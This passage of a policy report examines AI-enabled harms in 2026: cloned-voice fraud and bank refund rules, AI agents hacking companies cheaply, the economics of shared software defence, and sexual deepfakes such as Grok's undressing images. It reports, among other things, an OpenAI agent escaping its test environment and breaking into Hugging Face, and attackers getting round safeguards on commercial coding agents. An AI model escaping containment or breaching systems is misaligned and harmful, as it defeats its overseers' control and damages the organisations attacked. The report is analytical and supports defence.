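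In the first section's example, a criminal clones a dentist's voice and persuades the practice's receptionist to send $2,000 to a stranger. In Britain, a practice small enough to qualify would probably get its money back, less the excess. Under the EU's rules it would probably not get a refund, because the criminal posed as the dentist rather than the bank. In Singapore it would get nothing under the shared-responsibility rules. In Australia the result would depend on whether the bank, or the company that carried the call, had neglected a duty.

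The British rule is close to strict liability, under which a firm pays even if it took reasonable care. Banks therefore gain from any measure that stops scams, including measures no regulator has thought of. Under the Singaporean and Australian rules, a firm that has met its duties gains little from doing more. But those rules can cover phone companies and, in Australia, platforms, without making them pay for every scam that passes through their systems. The cheapest cost avoider among these firms depends on the type of scam. For example, a platform can check who buys an advertisement for an investment, but only a bank can see money arriving in a mule account.

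### Cloned voices and deepfake calls

Anyone can now clone a person's voice convincingly from a short recording. Criminals have used such tools in some very large frauds. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants were deepfakes of colleagues. IBTimes UK's *What Is a Deepfake?* (2026) reports that British banks warn that criminals are increasingly using cloned voices, deepfakes and invented identities. These warnings are evidence that criminals use the technology, but they do not measure the losses.

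UK Finance sorts scams by the story the criminal tells, not by the technology used, so it has no total for scams that use AI. A cloned voice should be most useful for posing as a bank, a police officer or a boss. But between 2021 and 2025, as voice cloning became cheap and widely available, cases in which the criminal posed as the police or a bank fell from 29,406 to 6,016, and losses to criminals posing as bosses more than halved.

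Fraud in telephone banking also fell, from £16.7 million in 2024 to £7.9 million in 2025, the lowest figure on record. The fall is surprising because some banks identify callers by their voices, and AI voice clones might be expected to get past these checks. UK Finance considers the voice-recognition software effective, but also notes that fewer people now use telephone banking.

Voice cloning may still have done harm, since impersonation scams might have fallen further without it. Losses from fake investments doubled between 2020 and 2025, and AI may have contributed, because criminals promote some of these investments with deepfake videos of celebrities. In its foreword to UK Finance's report, BioCatch, which sells fraud detection to banks, says it counted 62% more attempted scams at nine British institutions in 2025. AI could have made these attempts cheaper, and better defences could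 have stopped most of them. But the available figures do not support the claim that cloned voices have already caused a large rise in British losses.

### Training customers and delaying payments

UK Finance credits the fall in bank and police impersonation to advertising campaigns and to warnings that appear during a payment, but it offers no test of this. Banks also introduced checks on account names and improved their monitoring over the same period, and any of these measures could have caused the decline.

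Teaching people to recognise a fake voice looks unpromising. In *Warning: Humans Cannot Reliably Detect Speech Deepfakes* (2023), Kimberly Mai and colleagues at University College London played real and artificial speech to 529 people, who identified the artificial clips 73% of the time. Hearing examples beforehand improved their results only slightly. Unlike people answering an ordinary phone call, the participants knew that some clips were fake, and the technology has improved since. Advice that doesn't rely on recognising a fake voice, such as hanging up and calling back on a known number, is more useful, but people have to remember it while someone is pressing them to hurry.

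Bank checks work no matter how good the imitation is. When a customer sets up a payment, most British banks compare the name the customer enters with the name on the receiving account. If the receptionist types the dentist's name and the account belongs to a stranger, the bank shows a warning. Criminals can get round this by giving the stranger's name and an excuse for the difference, and the check doesn't stop a fake seller who gives the name that is on the account.

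Delaying a payment gives the victim time to think and the bank time to ask questions. This matters because stolen money moves quickly, and sending banks recovered only 16% of the value of eligible claims after the British rule began. Since October 2024 British banks have been able to hold a suspicious payment for up to an extra 72 hours. Many also have specialist staff who phone the customer to "break the spell". This often takes a conversation because the criminal has told the customer to ignore warnings.

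Branch staff can call the police when a customer seems to be paying a fraudster. In 2025 they did so 12,034 times, and UK Finance estimates that this prevented losses of £58.8 million, or about £4,900 per call. The estimate assumes that the customers would otherwise have lost the money. In Singapore, police have also been able since July 2025 to order banks to restrict a person's account for 30 days if that person refuses to believe they are being scammed.

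Nobody has separated the effect of delays from that of the other measures British banks took at the same time. Delays appear to have done honest customers only modest harm so far. Frontier Economics found that banks mostly delayed payments they considered risky, such as those going abroad or to cryptocurrency exchanges, and that use of Faster Payments kept growing. A delay also protects the people least able to recognise a cloned voice, provided the bank picks out the right payment. This is difficult when a large business makes an urgent transfer to a new supplier, because many of its genuine payments look the same.

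## AI-assisted hacking in 2026

A British customer who falls for a scam can usually get the money back from a bank, but a company that loses money to hackers has no such right. It pays for the clean-up unless an insurer does, and its customers may sue it for losing their data. Its security also depends on outsiders, including the developers of the software behind its website. In 2026 AI made break-ins much cheaper, which gave both companies and these outsiders more work.

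### How far the barrier has fallen

In December 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken over its hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. The network was well protected and had no deliberately planted weakness. The median cost with GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. No model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network until April.

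The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. Criminals can't normally use a closed model with its safeguards off. But if open-weight models stay about half a year behind closed ones in hacking, anyone will be able to download a model with similar hacking ability around mid-2027.

Fortune's *AI has made hacking cheap* (2026) describes tests in which AI agents (programs that use a model to plan and carry out tasks by themselves) completed security exercises for under $50 in model fees. Human researchers would have cost close to $100,000. However, the exercises had clear targets, and a real attacker often has to work out what to attack.

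Criminals now pay similar prices. Some of them use Cairn, an open-source program that coordinates AI agents. Snorre Fagerland's *Inside Cairn* (2026) describes more than 20 Cairn control panels that attackers had apparently left open to the internet, which let him watch them work. The busiest attacker was a Chinese-speaking hacker, whose victims Reuters identified in *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), carried by Claims Journal. The hacker described the preferred tactics in fewer than 100 Chinese characters and left the rest to the agents. From 25 September to mid-October, the agents tried more than 1,200 sites and broke into sites belonging to over 100 companies. A successful break-in typically took about 23 hours. The agents appeared to use both DeepSeek's models and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Fagerland estimated the total cost at roughly $5,000,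 or $50 per success.

That works out at about $4 per attempt, with one attempt in twelve succeeding. Because p × V must exceed c, a break-in was worth trying if success would bring in more than about $50. This figure leaves out the hacker's own time and the work of turning stolen data into money, but even with those included, very few businesses are too small to be worth attacking.

It is less clear how much harm the hacking did than how much it cost to carry out. Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took. The farm machinery maker Deere saw no sign that the hacker had reached sensitive information. The appliance maker SharkNinja lost control only of a separate product support site, and the site connected with the engine maker Cummins belonged to an outside supplier. Many large companies have neglected sites like these, and a hacker who breaks into one has not necessarily broken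 into the company's own systems.

Other attacks in 2026 were faster or did more damage. GreyNoise's *AI orchestrated campaign against PaperCut NG MF* describes an attack on users of PaperCut, a program that manages printers in schools and offices. On 1 September, AI agents got into 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 within an hour. In July, agents with almost no direction took more than 2,500 personnel records from Taiwanese government systems in about four days, according to Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster*. In September, another group's agents broke into 25 companies and stole at least 600,000 credit card records.

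In late November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks using AI agents. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models, or with illegally resold access to closed ones. The centre considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than earlier ones, but not new in kind. It thought good ordinary security would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

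### Which criminals have gained from AI

A few months earlier, AI seemed to have changed cybercrime very little. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, March 2026) drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels. Criminals were using AI mostly in schemes that already relied on automation, such as fake social media accounts, manipulated search results and some romance scams. Skilled hackers used chatbots much as other programmers do, to check for errors or look up commands. Beginners got little out of them, because ready-made attack scripts were easier to use. They also joined forums for company and status, which a chatbot can't supply. The researchers also found encouraging signs that safeguards on mainstream models were limiting some new kinds of harm.

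The study deliberately covers only cybercrime by amateurs and small criminal businesses, and leaves out governments and large organised gangs. People may also say little on a forum about a method that is making them money.

Even so, later events have made its finding about skill out of date. Rankiteo's *OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that in June researchers at the firm OALABS described a low-skilled attacker who had used Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents to breach 14 companies. The safeguards on these two leading commercial products had not prevented this. Attackers also no longer have to choose between a chatbot and a ready-made script, because Cairn is a ready-made program with the AI inside. Hughes and colleagues had foreseen something like Cairn. They thought the most disruptive possibility was a "cybercrime-gang-in-a-box" that would let one person do the work of many.

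Cairn does not yet do all the work of a criminal gang. The study identifies dull work, such as administration and getting the money out, as a main obstacle to growth, and an agent that breaks into a website does none of it. This may be one reason why a hundred break-ins produced so few reports of serious loss. Many attacks also still begin with social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access. The Next Web's *Attacks on US firms have moved from stealing data to stopping production* looks at Reuters' running list of American companies breached in 2026 and finds few exotic techniques. Social engineering recurs, and the people tricked usually work for a contractor.

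### Three kinds of joint defence

When a hacker gets into a large company through its contractor, the company's own security spending has done little to protect it. The economist Jack Hirshleifer analysed such problems in a 1983 article, *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot*. He imagined an island where each resident builds the stretch of sea wall in front of their land. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, so everyone's safety depends on the least careful resident. Missile defence is different because one accurate shot is enough, so only the best effort counts. In many other cases, everyone's efforts add up. Hal Varian, later Google's chief economist, applied these distinctions to computer systems in *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004).

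If x₁ to xₙ are the efforts of the n parties, the level of protection in each case is:

| Kind of defence | Protection | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | The smallest of x₁ … xₙ | Several contractors have accounts on one company's network |
| Best effort | The largest of x₁ … xₙ | Someone finds and repairs a flaw in shared software |
| Sum of efforts | x₁ + … + xₙ | Companies pool their reports of attacks |

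Varian showed that the result of self-interest depends on how the parties' efforts combine. When security depends on the weakest party, any effort beyond that party's is wasted, so the party with the least to gain from security relative to its costs sets the level for everyone. A large company may therefore do better to pay for its contractors' protection than to buy more of its own. When security depends on the total effort or only on the best effort, the party with the most to gain tends to do all the work while the others rely on it.

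Even that party does too little, because it considers only its own losses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 small firms use the same free program, and that a flaw in it would cost each of them $2,000. A unit of checking costs $1,000, and x units give a probability of 1 − e^(−x) of finding the flaw in time. A firm acting alone keeps paying until another unit would save it less than it costs:

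2,000 × e^(−x) = 1,000, so x ≈ 0.69

It spends about $690, the chance of finding the flaw is 50%, and the other 9,999 firms spend nothing. Acting together, the firms would count the full $20 million at stake:

20,000,000 × e^(−x) = 1,000, so x ≈ 9.9

They would spend $9,900, or about a dollar each, and almost certainly find the flaw, but nobody collects the money. Underfunded projects such as OpenSSL, on which so much other software depends, are in roughly this position.

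In July 2026 the White House announced a group in which AI developers and operators of critical infrastructure would share what they know about software flaws, McDowell News' *CYBERATTACKS ON THE RISE* reports. Industry support was muted, according to the headline of Cybersecurity Docket's *White House AI Cyber Clearinghouse Draws Muted Industry Support*. One possible reason, based on Varian's analysis, is that a company can benefit from other people's reports without filing any.

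### The emergency repair of PHP

PHP is a free programming language that runs on an estimated 70% of websites. Volunteers maintain it, along with a few developers paid by a sponsor-funded foundation. In October 2026, security researchers using OpenAI and Google models found two critical flaws in it. The project released emergency fixes on 21 October, after word of the flaws leaked.

The repair was a best effort, made once by a few people and free to everyone, but each organisation had to install it for itself. *AI sharpens cat-and-mouse hacking battle as companies strengthen defences*, a Reuters report by Sterling, Rhodes and Ersen (2026), describes how governments and companies from Tokyo to Helsinki took websites offline as a precaution. Holcim, a Swiss maker of building materials, took its site down at about 9.30 in the evening, installed the repair and was back online before midnight.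 Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, saw attempts to exploit the flaws rise from thousands to millions within hours.

Holcim had staff who could do this at night. A hospital may first have to check that the new version won't interfere with its other systems, and a small firm may have to find the person who built its website. Suppose, again with invented figures, that ten programmers spend 40 hours each writing a repair, and a million website owners then spend half an hour each installing it. Writing the repair takes 400 hours in total, and installing it takes 500,000. If 1,000 hosting companies instead spent eight hours each installing it for all their customers, installation would take 8,000 hours. Ionos, a German hosting company with seven million customers, now uses AI tools to install repairs on its own systems around the clock. Its technology chief said that a team working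 office hours was "no longer good enough".

The response to PHP seems to have worked. SC Media reported on 26 October that attacks had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but there were no reports of mass exploitation. It is hard to say how much of this was because owners hurried and how much was because attackers were slower than people feared.

Such emergencies are becoming routine. Researchers and companies reported nearly 37,000 software flaws in the third quarter of 2026, three times as many as a year earlier. Each flaw that defenders find and repair leaves one fewer for attackers to discover, but attackers can also learn from published repairs, as with Firefox, so a rise in discoveries leaves owners who update late worse off. *Tusenvis av norske servere rammet* (Jørgenrud, 2026) reports that in November critical flaws affected 99% of the known Norwegian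 web servers that use Nginx, another widely used program, and that the national security authority issued a broad warning.

Some owners don't know that they have anything to update. *To norske kjølelagre hacket* (Seglsten, 2026) reports that hackers got into the cold-room systems of two Norwegian businesses, neither of which had realised that the systems could be reached from the internet. The security firm Claroty had published weaknesses in refrigeration controllers in August, and attacks on supermarket fridges began in France on 11 October. Claroty then reproduced the attack on a test device in 28 minutes, using ordinary AI tools and spending $6. In early November hackers raised the temperature of fridges and freezers in a dozen European countries, and shops had to throw away food worth millions of dollars. Claroty's warning had given everyone two months to act, but shopkeepers are unlikely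 to read research on refrigeration controllers. The manufacturers and installers could have reached the owners much more easily.

### Defence that AI developers pay for

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its model Claude Mythos Preview to the public because it was so good at hacking. Instead, Anthropic offered the model to selected defenders in a programme called Project Glasswing. The first partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits for the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

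Surnow's *Who Pays?*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports Anthropic's own account of the results, in which large technology companies found flaws five to ten times as fast as before and the total passed 10,000 within a month. The partners make much of the software that everyone else uses, so this is best-effort defence on a large scale. When Apple or Microsoft repairs a flaw, most customers receive the repair automatically, including small businesses, such as dental practices, that have never heard of Glasswing.

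The $100 million in credits overstates what Anthropic gave up, because the credits are for its own product. They also pay for finding flaws, while someone else has to check each one and write the fix. A large company can assign employees to this work, but a sudden increase in reports can burden a volunteer project, especially if many are wrong. In January 2026 the maintainers of curl, a free data-transfer program built into many kinds of devices, stopped paying rewards for reported flaws because they were receiving so many worthless reports written with AI. The $4 million in donations may therefore help such projects more per dollar than the credits.

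In February 2026 OpenAI began to give vetted security professionals access to its models with fewer restrictions on hacking tasks, and set aside $10 million in credits for defenders. *Boardroom AI talks turn from job cuts to cyber threats* (Revell, 2026) reports that by November the head of the accounting firm KPMG in the United States was naming Glasswing and OpenAI's newer programme, Daybreak, as reasons why chief executives wanted to talk about hacking.

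Safeguards that stop attackers also hinder defenders. Surnow reports complaints from prominent security researchers that these safeguards have made the public versions of the best models nearly useless to them. Vetting is meant to solve this problem and does give some defenders access, but those without a security team, who most need help, are unlikely to apply.

### The August letter and its signatories

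On 27 August 2026 OpenAI published an open letter with more than 100 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Visa, Mastercard and the security company CrowdStrike. The signatories warned of a "limited window" to strengthen defences before AI-driven attacks became much more capable, according to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026). They asked every organisation to "raise the security bar", and asked governments to coordinate defence and give essential services, such as hospitals and water utilities, access to defensive technology, according to The Daily Upside's *Act now or pay later*.

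One objection to the letter is that some of its signatories had helped to create the danger. The News International's *OpenAI, Google, 100+ firms warn of AI hacking surge* (2026) points out that several had watched attackers use their systems over the summer. Some incidents involved no criminal, as when an OpenAI agent escaped from the company's test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The Irish Times' *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing* (2026) reads the letter as a sign that the developers doubt their ability to control their models.

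The objection doesn't refute the warning, which attacks in the following months bore out. The objection matters more for the request about hospitals and water utilities. If governments buy defensive tools for them from the signatories, taxpayers will pay some of the same companies whose models made the tools necessary. Surnow calls Anthropic both the largest threat to cybersecurity and the main supplier of the solution, and notes that its valuation and the demand for its models rose after it announced Mythos. Shares in several security companies also rose. None of this shows that anyone exaggerated, since a company can profit from a threat and still describe it accurately, but it is a reason to ask for the tools at cost or for free.

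Executives argued about the same issue at the Reuters NEXT conference in New York in early December. The chief executive of the food company Kraft Heinz said that the makers of AI models should bear more responsibility and that self-regulation was not enough, according to *AI网络攻击激增 企业高管质疑科技巨头责任归属* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 中财网. He was unsure who should ultimately pay for an attack. The head of the delivery company UPS thought that businesses also had duties. UPS holds 70 petabytes of data (70 million gigabytes) and is responsible for it if something goes wrong. She wanted AI laboratories and businesses to agree on how to share the cost of security, but expected the answer to depend on the case. She added that a company might once have taken seven days to fix a flaw, and that this was now far too long.

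Google's head of infrastructure replied that AI also finds and repairs flaws faster, and can help prove mathematically that software is safe. The Ukrainian site InternetUA reports in *Компанії сперечаються, хто має платити за збитки від AI-атак* (2026) that he compared the demand that AI developers pay to blaming computer makers for crimes people commit on their machines. The comparison suits an open-weight model better than one like Gemini, whose use Google can monitor. Whether or not the law should make developers pay, a hacked business can't count on it for now.

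### Small and foreign firms

Surnow argues that the heaviest losses may fall on small firms and on firms outside the United States. Criminals who want large ransoms prefer rich targets, but rich targets can afford the best protection. For two months only about 50 organisations had access to Mythos. The number later rose to about 200, most of them large multinationals. A small firm that gained access might still be unable to pay for the model or for someone to operate it. The American government has also tried to keep the strongest models from foreign firms, so hackers seeking large ransoms may turn to victims abroad.

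This is a forecast, and the largest known losses of 2026 were at big companies. Hackers stole $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. Ahold Delhaize, a Dutch supermarket group, lost more than €200 million in sales after an intrusion in October forced it to take its websites and apps offline for a week. Ahold survived with a profit warning, but a much smaller loss could close a small firm. Ahold's finance chief told Sterling and colleagues that smaller companies were particularly exposed.

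The argument from access is only partly convincing, because a small firm benefits when Microsoft uses Mythos on Windows. But the firm gets no such benefit for a program that a local contractor wrote for it, or for a cold room that somebody connected to the internet by mistake. Obscurity used to protect such systems. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) explains that finding a flaw and building an attack on it is a fixed cost, which a criminal can recover only if the software has enough users. If the work costs $50,000 and each of 200 users is worth $100 to the criminal, the attack loses money, but if the work costs only $500, the attack is profitable.

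Surnow proposes that AI companies, or someone they trust, check the networks of small and foreign firms without handing over the model. This would avoid the problem of vetting and give firms the expertise as well as the software. It leaves open who would pay for the checks, and firms would still have to act on the results.

### What basic protection costs

Most of the attacks so far have exploited old weaknesses. Softprom's *AI-Agent Cyberattacks* (2026) examined three incidents from that year and found that the agents had mostly failed where the victims had proper login checks and up-to-date software. Deepwatch's *Active Exploitation, AI-Orchestrated Attacks, RCE, Session Hijacking* describes another campaign in which login checks initially stopped the agents, but the attacker then used what they had learned to break in by hand elsewhere. Both companies sell security, but the British cyber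 centre, which doesn't, reached much the same conclusion.

The cheapest effective measure is probably a second proof of identity at login, such as a code from a phone. Lucas Meyer and colleagues at Microsoft estimated in 2023 that it cut the risk of a business account takeover by more than 99%, and by 98.6% when the password had already leaked. Many email and office services include it at no extra charge. However, it doesn't protect against flaws in the website itself, and staff have to use it every day.

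Britain has tried to define a minimum standard of security for small organisations with a certificate called Cyber Essentials. It covers firewalls, safe settings, prompt updates, limits on who can access what, and protection against malicious software. For a firm with fewer than ten employees, the assessment costs a little over £300 plus tax, not counting the time and equipment needed to pass. The government says that organisations with these measures make 92% fewer claims on cyber insurance. Careful firms are more likely to seek a certificate, so the measures probably cause only part of that reduction, but even a small part would be worth the price.

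AI has made the 14-day deadline that Cyber Essentials sets for installing critical updates look dated. According to Surnow, the time between the announcement of a flaw and its first use in an attack fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 1.5 days in 2026. A firm could meet the deadline and still be open to attack for twelve days. It can't reasonably keep someone on duty every night to install updates, but its software could update itself. Automatic updates sometimes break things, which is why hospitals are wary of them, but for most small organisations updating late is now the greater risk.

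### The duties of software makers

Only the maker of software can make it update itself or release it with fewer flaws. In the United States, however, the company that was hacked tends to face the legal action. Several public bodies sued Change Healthcare, a payment processor for hospitals and doctors, after a ransomware attack, and the credit agency Equifax paid at least $575 million to settle claims over a data breach. Software makers usually disclaim liability in their licences. The main federal law against hacking lets victims sue the hacker but expressly bars claims under it for negligent software design. SolarWinds was not held liable for the 2020 attack in which thousands of customers received a malicious update to its network software.

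The Biden administration's National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023 said responsibility should rest with those "most capable of taking action to prevent bad outcomes", which is close to the idea of the cheapest cost avoider. It proposed a law to stop large software makers from disclaiming all liability by contract. Companies that followed recognised methods of secure development would be protected from lawsuits, and volunteers who wrote open-source components would not be liable when a company used those components in its products.

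Congress never passed such a law. In 2024 the government's cybersecurity agency persuaded more than 250 companies to sign a voluntary pledge to design their products more securely. From 2022 the government also required its own suppliers to declare that they developed software securely. In January 2025 Joe Biden ordered them to supply evidence as well, but Donald Trump cancelled that requirement in June. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew the general requirement for a declaration and left each agency to decide what to ask for. American policy has moved away from the 2023 strategy while attacks have become cheaper.

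There are good reasons to be cautious about liability. No development method removes every flaw, and a maker that had to pay for every break-in would raise its prices or stop selling to hospitals. Legal protection for careful makers would limit this problem but, like Singapore's rules for banks, would give them little reason to do more than the law required. Strict rules might also leave customers with fewer suppliers, because a large maker could absorb costs that would ruin a small one.

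AI strengthens the case for a duty in one respect. A court that asks whether a maker took reasonable care will consider what further care would have cost. When a thorough search for flaws took specialists months, a maker could plausibly call it too expensive. Large software companies can now have a model do much of that search before release. Kia had a similar choice when it left out a cheap immobiliser. A missing immobiliser is easy to identify afterwards, but in a software case the court will have to decide which flaws a reasonable search would have found.

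## Sexual deepfakes

A sexual deepfake is a realistic but fake sexual picture or video of a real person, and making one requires only an ordinary photograph. A small firm can protect itself by turning on automatic updates, but a girl has no similar defence against a classmate who wants a naked picture of her. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Koever, 2026) found that users of a typical "nudify" site, which strips the clothes from people in photographs, sign up with an email address, upload a portrait and get the first few pictures free.

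In the inequality p × V > c, the cost of trying, c, is now close to zero, and the victim can do little about p or V. Private accounts keep some photographs from strangers, but an abuser needs only one, and a classmate can take it with a phone. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Telegram deepfake bots are built to survive takedowns* points out that a school photograph is enough. The only complete precaution is to stay out of pictures, which is hardly possible for a pupil or a politician.

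### Who the targets are

In a 2025 survey of 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 by Thorn, a child-protection organisation, 6% said someone had made a deepfake nude of them. SWGfL, a British charity, estimates that more than 369,000 women in the UK suffer intimate image abuse each year, but that figure includes real pictures shared without consent.

Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked four men and 46 women, about one in six of the female members, to sexual deepfakes. Only eight members, all women, had a manipulated picture online at the time, so the one-in-six figure overstates how many had a fake picture in circulation. For 22 members, a page showed their biography or portrait beside a link to a nudify tool, which a woman may find almost as upsetting as a fake picture. Many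 other results were search listings for pages that no longer existed.

Many targets are private people. For *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) read 1,000 opening posts from a board for adult requests on the anonymous forum 4chan. About 86% asked for a deepfake. Most of these requests were for deepfakes of a private person, whom the poster often described as a girlfriend, wife, colleague or classmate.

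### The work left to victims and schools

A victim has to find the pictures, which may be on sites she has never heard of, and report them to each site separately. Suppose, with invented figures, that she finds 30 copies and each report takes 20 minutes. She spends ten hours undoing what a stranger did in two minutes, and has to look at the pictures again for each report.

Reporting fake sexual pictures to a social network doesn't always get them removed. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation's *Grok Still Allows Undressing of Women, Despite New Geo-based Restrictions* describes how Ashley St. Clair, an American writer, reported such pictures of herself to X. The company removed some and replied that others broke no rules. Search results can also remain after a site is shut down. Shultz and colleagues found that Google still listed results for ten members of parliament from a site that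 the authorities had seized almost four months earlier.

Figures on how much victims spend are scarce, but some of the other harms are clear. The *Statement* (2026) from Ofcom, the British media regulator, lists psychological, professional and social harm, made worse by the fear that a picture will resurface. Shultz and colleagues cite research in which 22% of women in politics who had experienced digital abuse had considered leaving politics.

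Schools have to investigate, inform parents and the police, and keep the pupils involved apart, and some do it badly. In November 2024, Lancaster Country Day School in Pennsylvania cancelled classes and its head left, after parents accused the school of failing to act on an early tip about fake nudes of its pupils. A school in Louisiana expelled a 13-year-old girl after she hit a boy who was showing a fake nude of her on the school bus, the Associated Press reported in 2025.

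### How fingerprint matching works

StopNCII, a free service run by SWGfL, reduces the reporting that adult victims have to do. They can turn a picture into a digital fingerprint, or hash, on their own device (Ofcom, 2026). Participating platforms receive only the hash and can block uploads that match it.

An ordinary computer hash changes completely when a single pixel does, so these services use perceptual hashes, which stay similar for pictures that look similar. In a simple version, the software shrinks the picture to a grid of 16 by 16 grey squares and writes 1 for each square brighter than the average and 0 for each darker one. This gives 256 digits. Two pictures match if

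d ≤ t

where d is the number of digits that differ and t is a limit the platform chooses. Unrelated pictures differ in about half the digits, or 128. Saving a picture at lower quality might change ten, so a limit of 30 would still catch it. Mirroring or cropping it might change a hundred, and the copy would get through. Raising the limit catches more altered copies but also blocks more innocent pictures.

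If the abuser uses the tool again to make a picture from the same portrait in another pose, the new picture won't match anything in the database, and the victim has to find it too before she can register it. Software can also look for nudity in new uploads, but it can't tell whether the person shown consented.

Since 30 September 2026, Ofcom has expected platforms in Britain to use hash matching or show that they have an equally effective alternative. Platforms that don't comply can be fined up to 10% of their global revenue. This moves some of the work to companies that can do it automatically. The rule targets what a ministerial statement on Parallel Parliament (2026) calls "known" images, so it limits the spread of an image after it has harmed someone.

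### Grok in January 2026

The company that runs an image tool can act before a picture is made. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account on X. In late December 2025, users began replying to women's posts and asking Grok to undress the women, and Grok posted the pictures publicly underneath. On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. A press article in the record of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) reports that Grok produced more than 4.4 million images between then and 8 January, 14 times as many as in the nine days before.

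The New York Times estimated that 1.8 million of these sexualised someone, according to *Asking Grok to delete fake nudes may force victims to sue*. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated a total of over 3 million in 11 days, including 23,000 images of children. Its figure may be too high, because the group did not check whether pictures were already sexual before Grok edited them.

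In a sample from the last week of December, AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that 53% of Grok's images on X showed people in minimal clothing, 81% of them women. X limited the tool to paying subscribers on 9 January, and a few days later said it would stop Grok from putting real people in revealing clothes. AI Forensics reports that the share had fallen below 10% by 13–14 January. Some users may have stopped because of the outcry, but such a quick fall suggests that the company, unlike the victims, could have prevented much of the abuse at any time.

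The limits on X did not cover Grok's own website and app, which still made more explicit pictures. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) shows that the problem continued into June.

Musk's companies had spent little on prevention. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. EU law already required X to assess the risks of its service, but none of its three annual reports mentioned Grok. One rated the spread of child abuse images a "low risk item". The European Commission was still investigating in December 2026.

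### Bans on nudify tools, and the firms behind them

On 2 December 2026 the EU banned AI systems that make realistic sexual pictures of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The ban also affects general-purpose image tools, because providers must build in adequate safeguards before they offer a system in the EU (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of global turnover.

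Mantzarlis (2026) reports in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that nine of the ten most-visited nudify sites were still available in Germany and Italy that morning. The ten had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October and more than 38 million worldwide. Many asked users to tick a box confirming that the person in the picture had consented. In a test, ten sites were given an AI-generated portrait, which they had no way to distinguish from a picture of a real person. None refused it because of its content, and six produced a nude for free.

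One day is too short to judge a ban, but many operators are anonymous or outside the EU, so fines may never reach them. It may be easier to act against the firms they depend on. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) identifies 11 kinds of technology behind sexual deepfakes, including search engines, app stores, advertising platforms, web hosts and payment processors. Mantzarlis found that the nudify sites relied on Google and the web-services company Cloudflare, and that the platform behind one of them advertised on Meta. When a host drops a site, it acts once on behalf of everyone whose picture might have ended up there.

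App stores have so far acted mostly after others complained. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, counted 55 nudify apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's, and both companies then removed some of them. According to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026), the European Commission has formally asked Apple, Google and Meta what they are doing to stop the spread of such tools. Payment firms have limited power. When card processors dropped Civitai, a site where people share image models, it turned to cryptocurrency.

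### The 48-hour rule in America

In May 2025, the Take It Down Act made it a federal crime in the United States to publish intimate pictures of people, including deepfakes, without their consent. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove such pictures within 48 hours of receiving a valid request. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) gives the civil penalty as $53,088 per violation. Platforms must also make reasonable efforts to remove known copies, so that victims don't have to report each copy on the same site.

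The victim still has to find the picture, and to complain to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) if the platform does nothing. The FTC (2026) opened a website for these complaints on the first day. It also sent letters to 12 nudify companies that seemed to have no procedure for removal requests, telling them to comply immediately or face legal action. But a removal procedure does little about a nudify site's main product, since users can download the picture and post it elsewhere.

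### Whether users moved elsewhere

Reddit banned its deepfake forum in February 2018, and within about a week a dedicated site, MrDeepfakes, had opened. It became the best-known site of its kind, and closed in May 2025 when a service provider cut it off, a week after the House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro examined what happened next on 4chan and two other large sites, which they do not name. For each site, they combined other kinds of pornography into a comparison group that had followed the same trend as deepfakes before these events. Over the next 23 weeks, the 4chan request board averaged about 3,300 more posts a week than expected from the comparison group. The deepfake section of one unnamed site averaged 737 more, and AI-generated pornography on the other averaged 103 more. Two other categories on that last site showed no significant change.

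The researchers interpret this as displacement, but most of the increase must have had another cause. MrDeepfakes had 48,734 posts in about seven years, or roughly 130 a week, though the site was probably busier towards the end. The first site alone gained more than five times that number a week, and its rise began in March, before either event. Image tools were improving quickly in 2025, which would have increased deepfakes but not the ordinary pornography in the comparison group. The study is better evidence that the new law and the closure failed to reduce deepfakes on these sites than that they drove deepfakes there. It also ends in September 2025, eight months before platforms had to remove anything.

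### Objections to acting upstream

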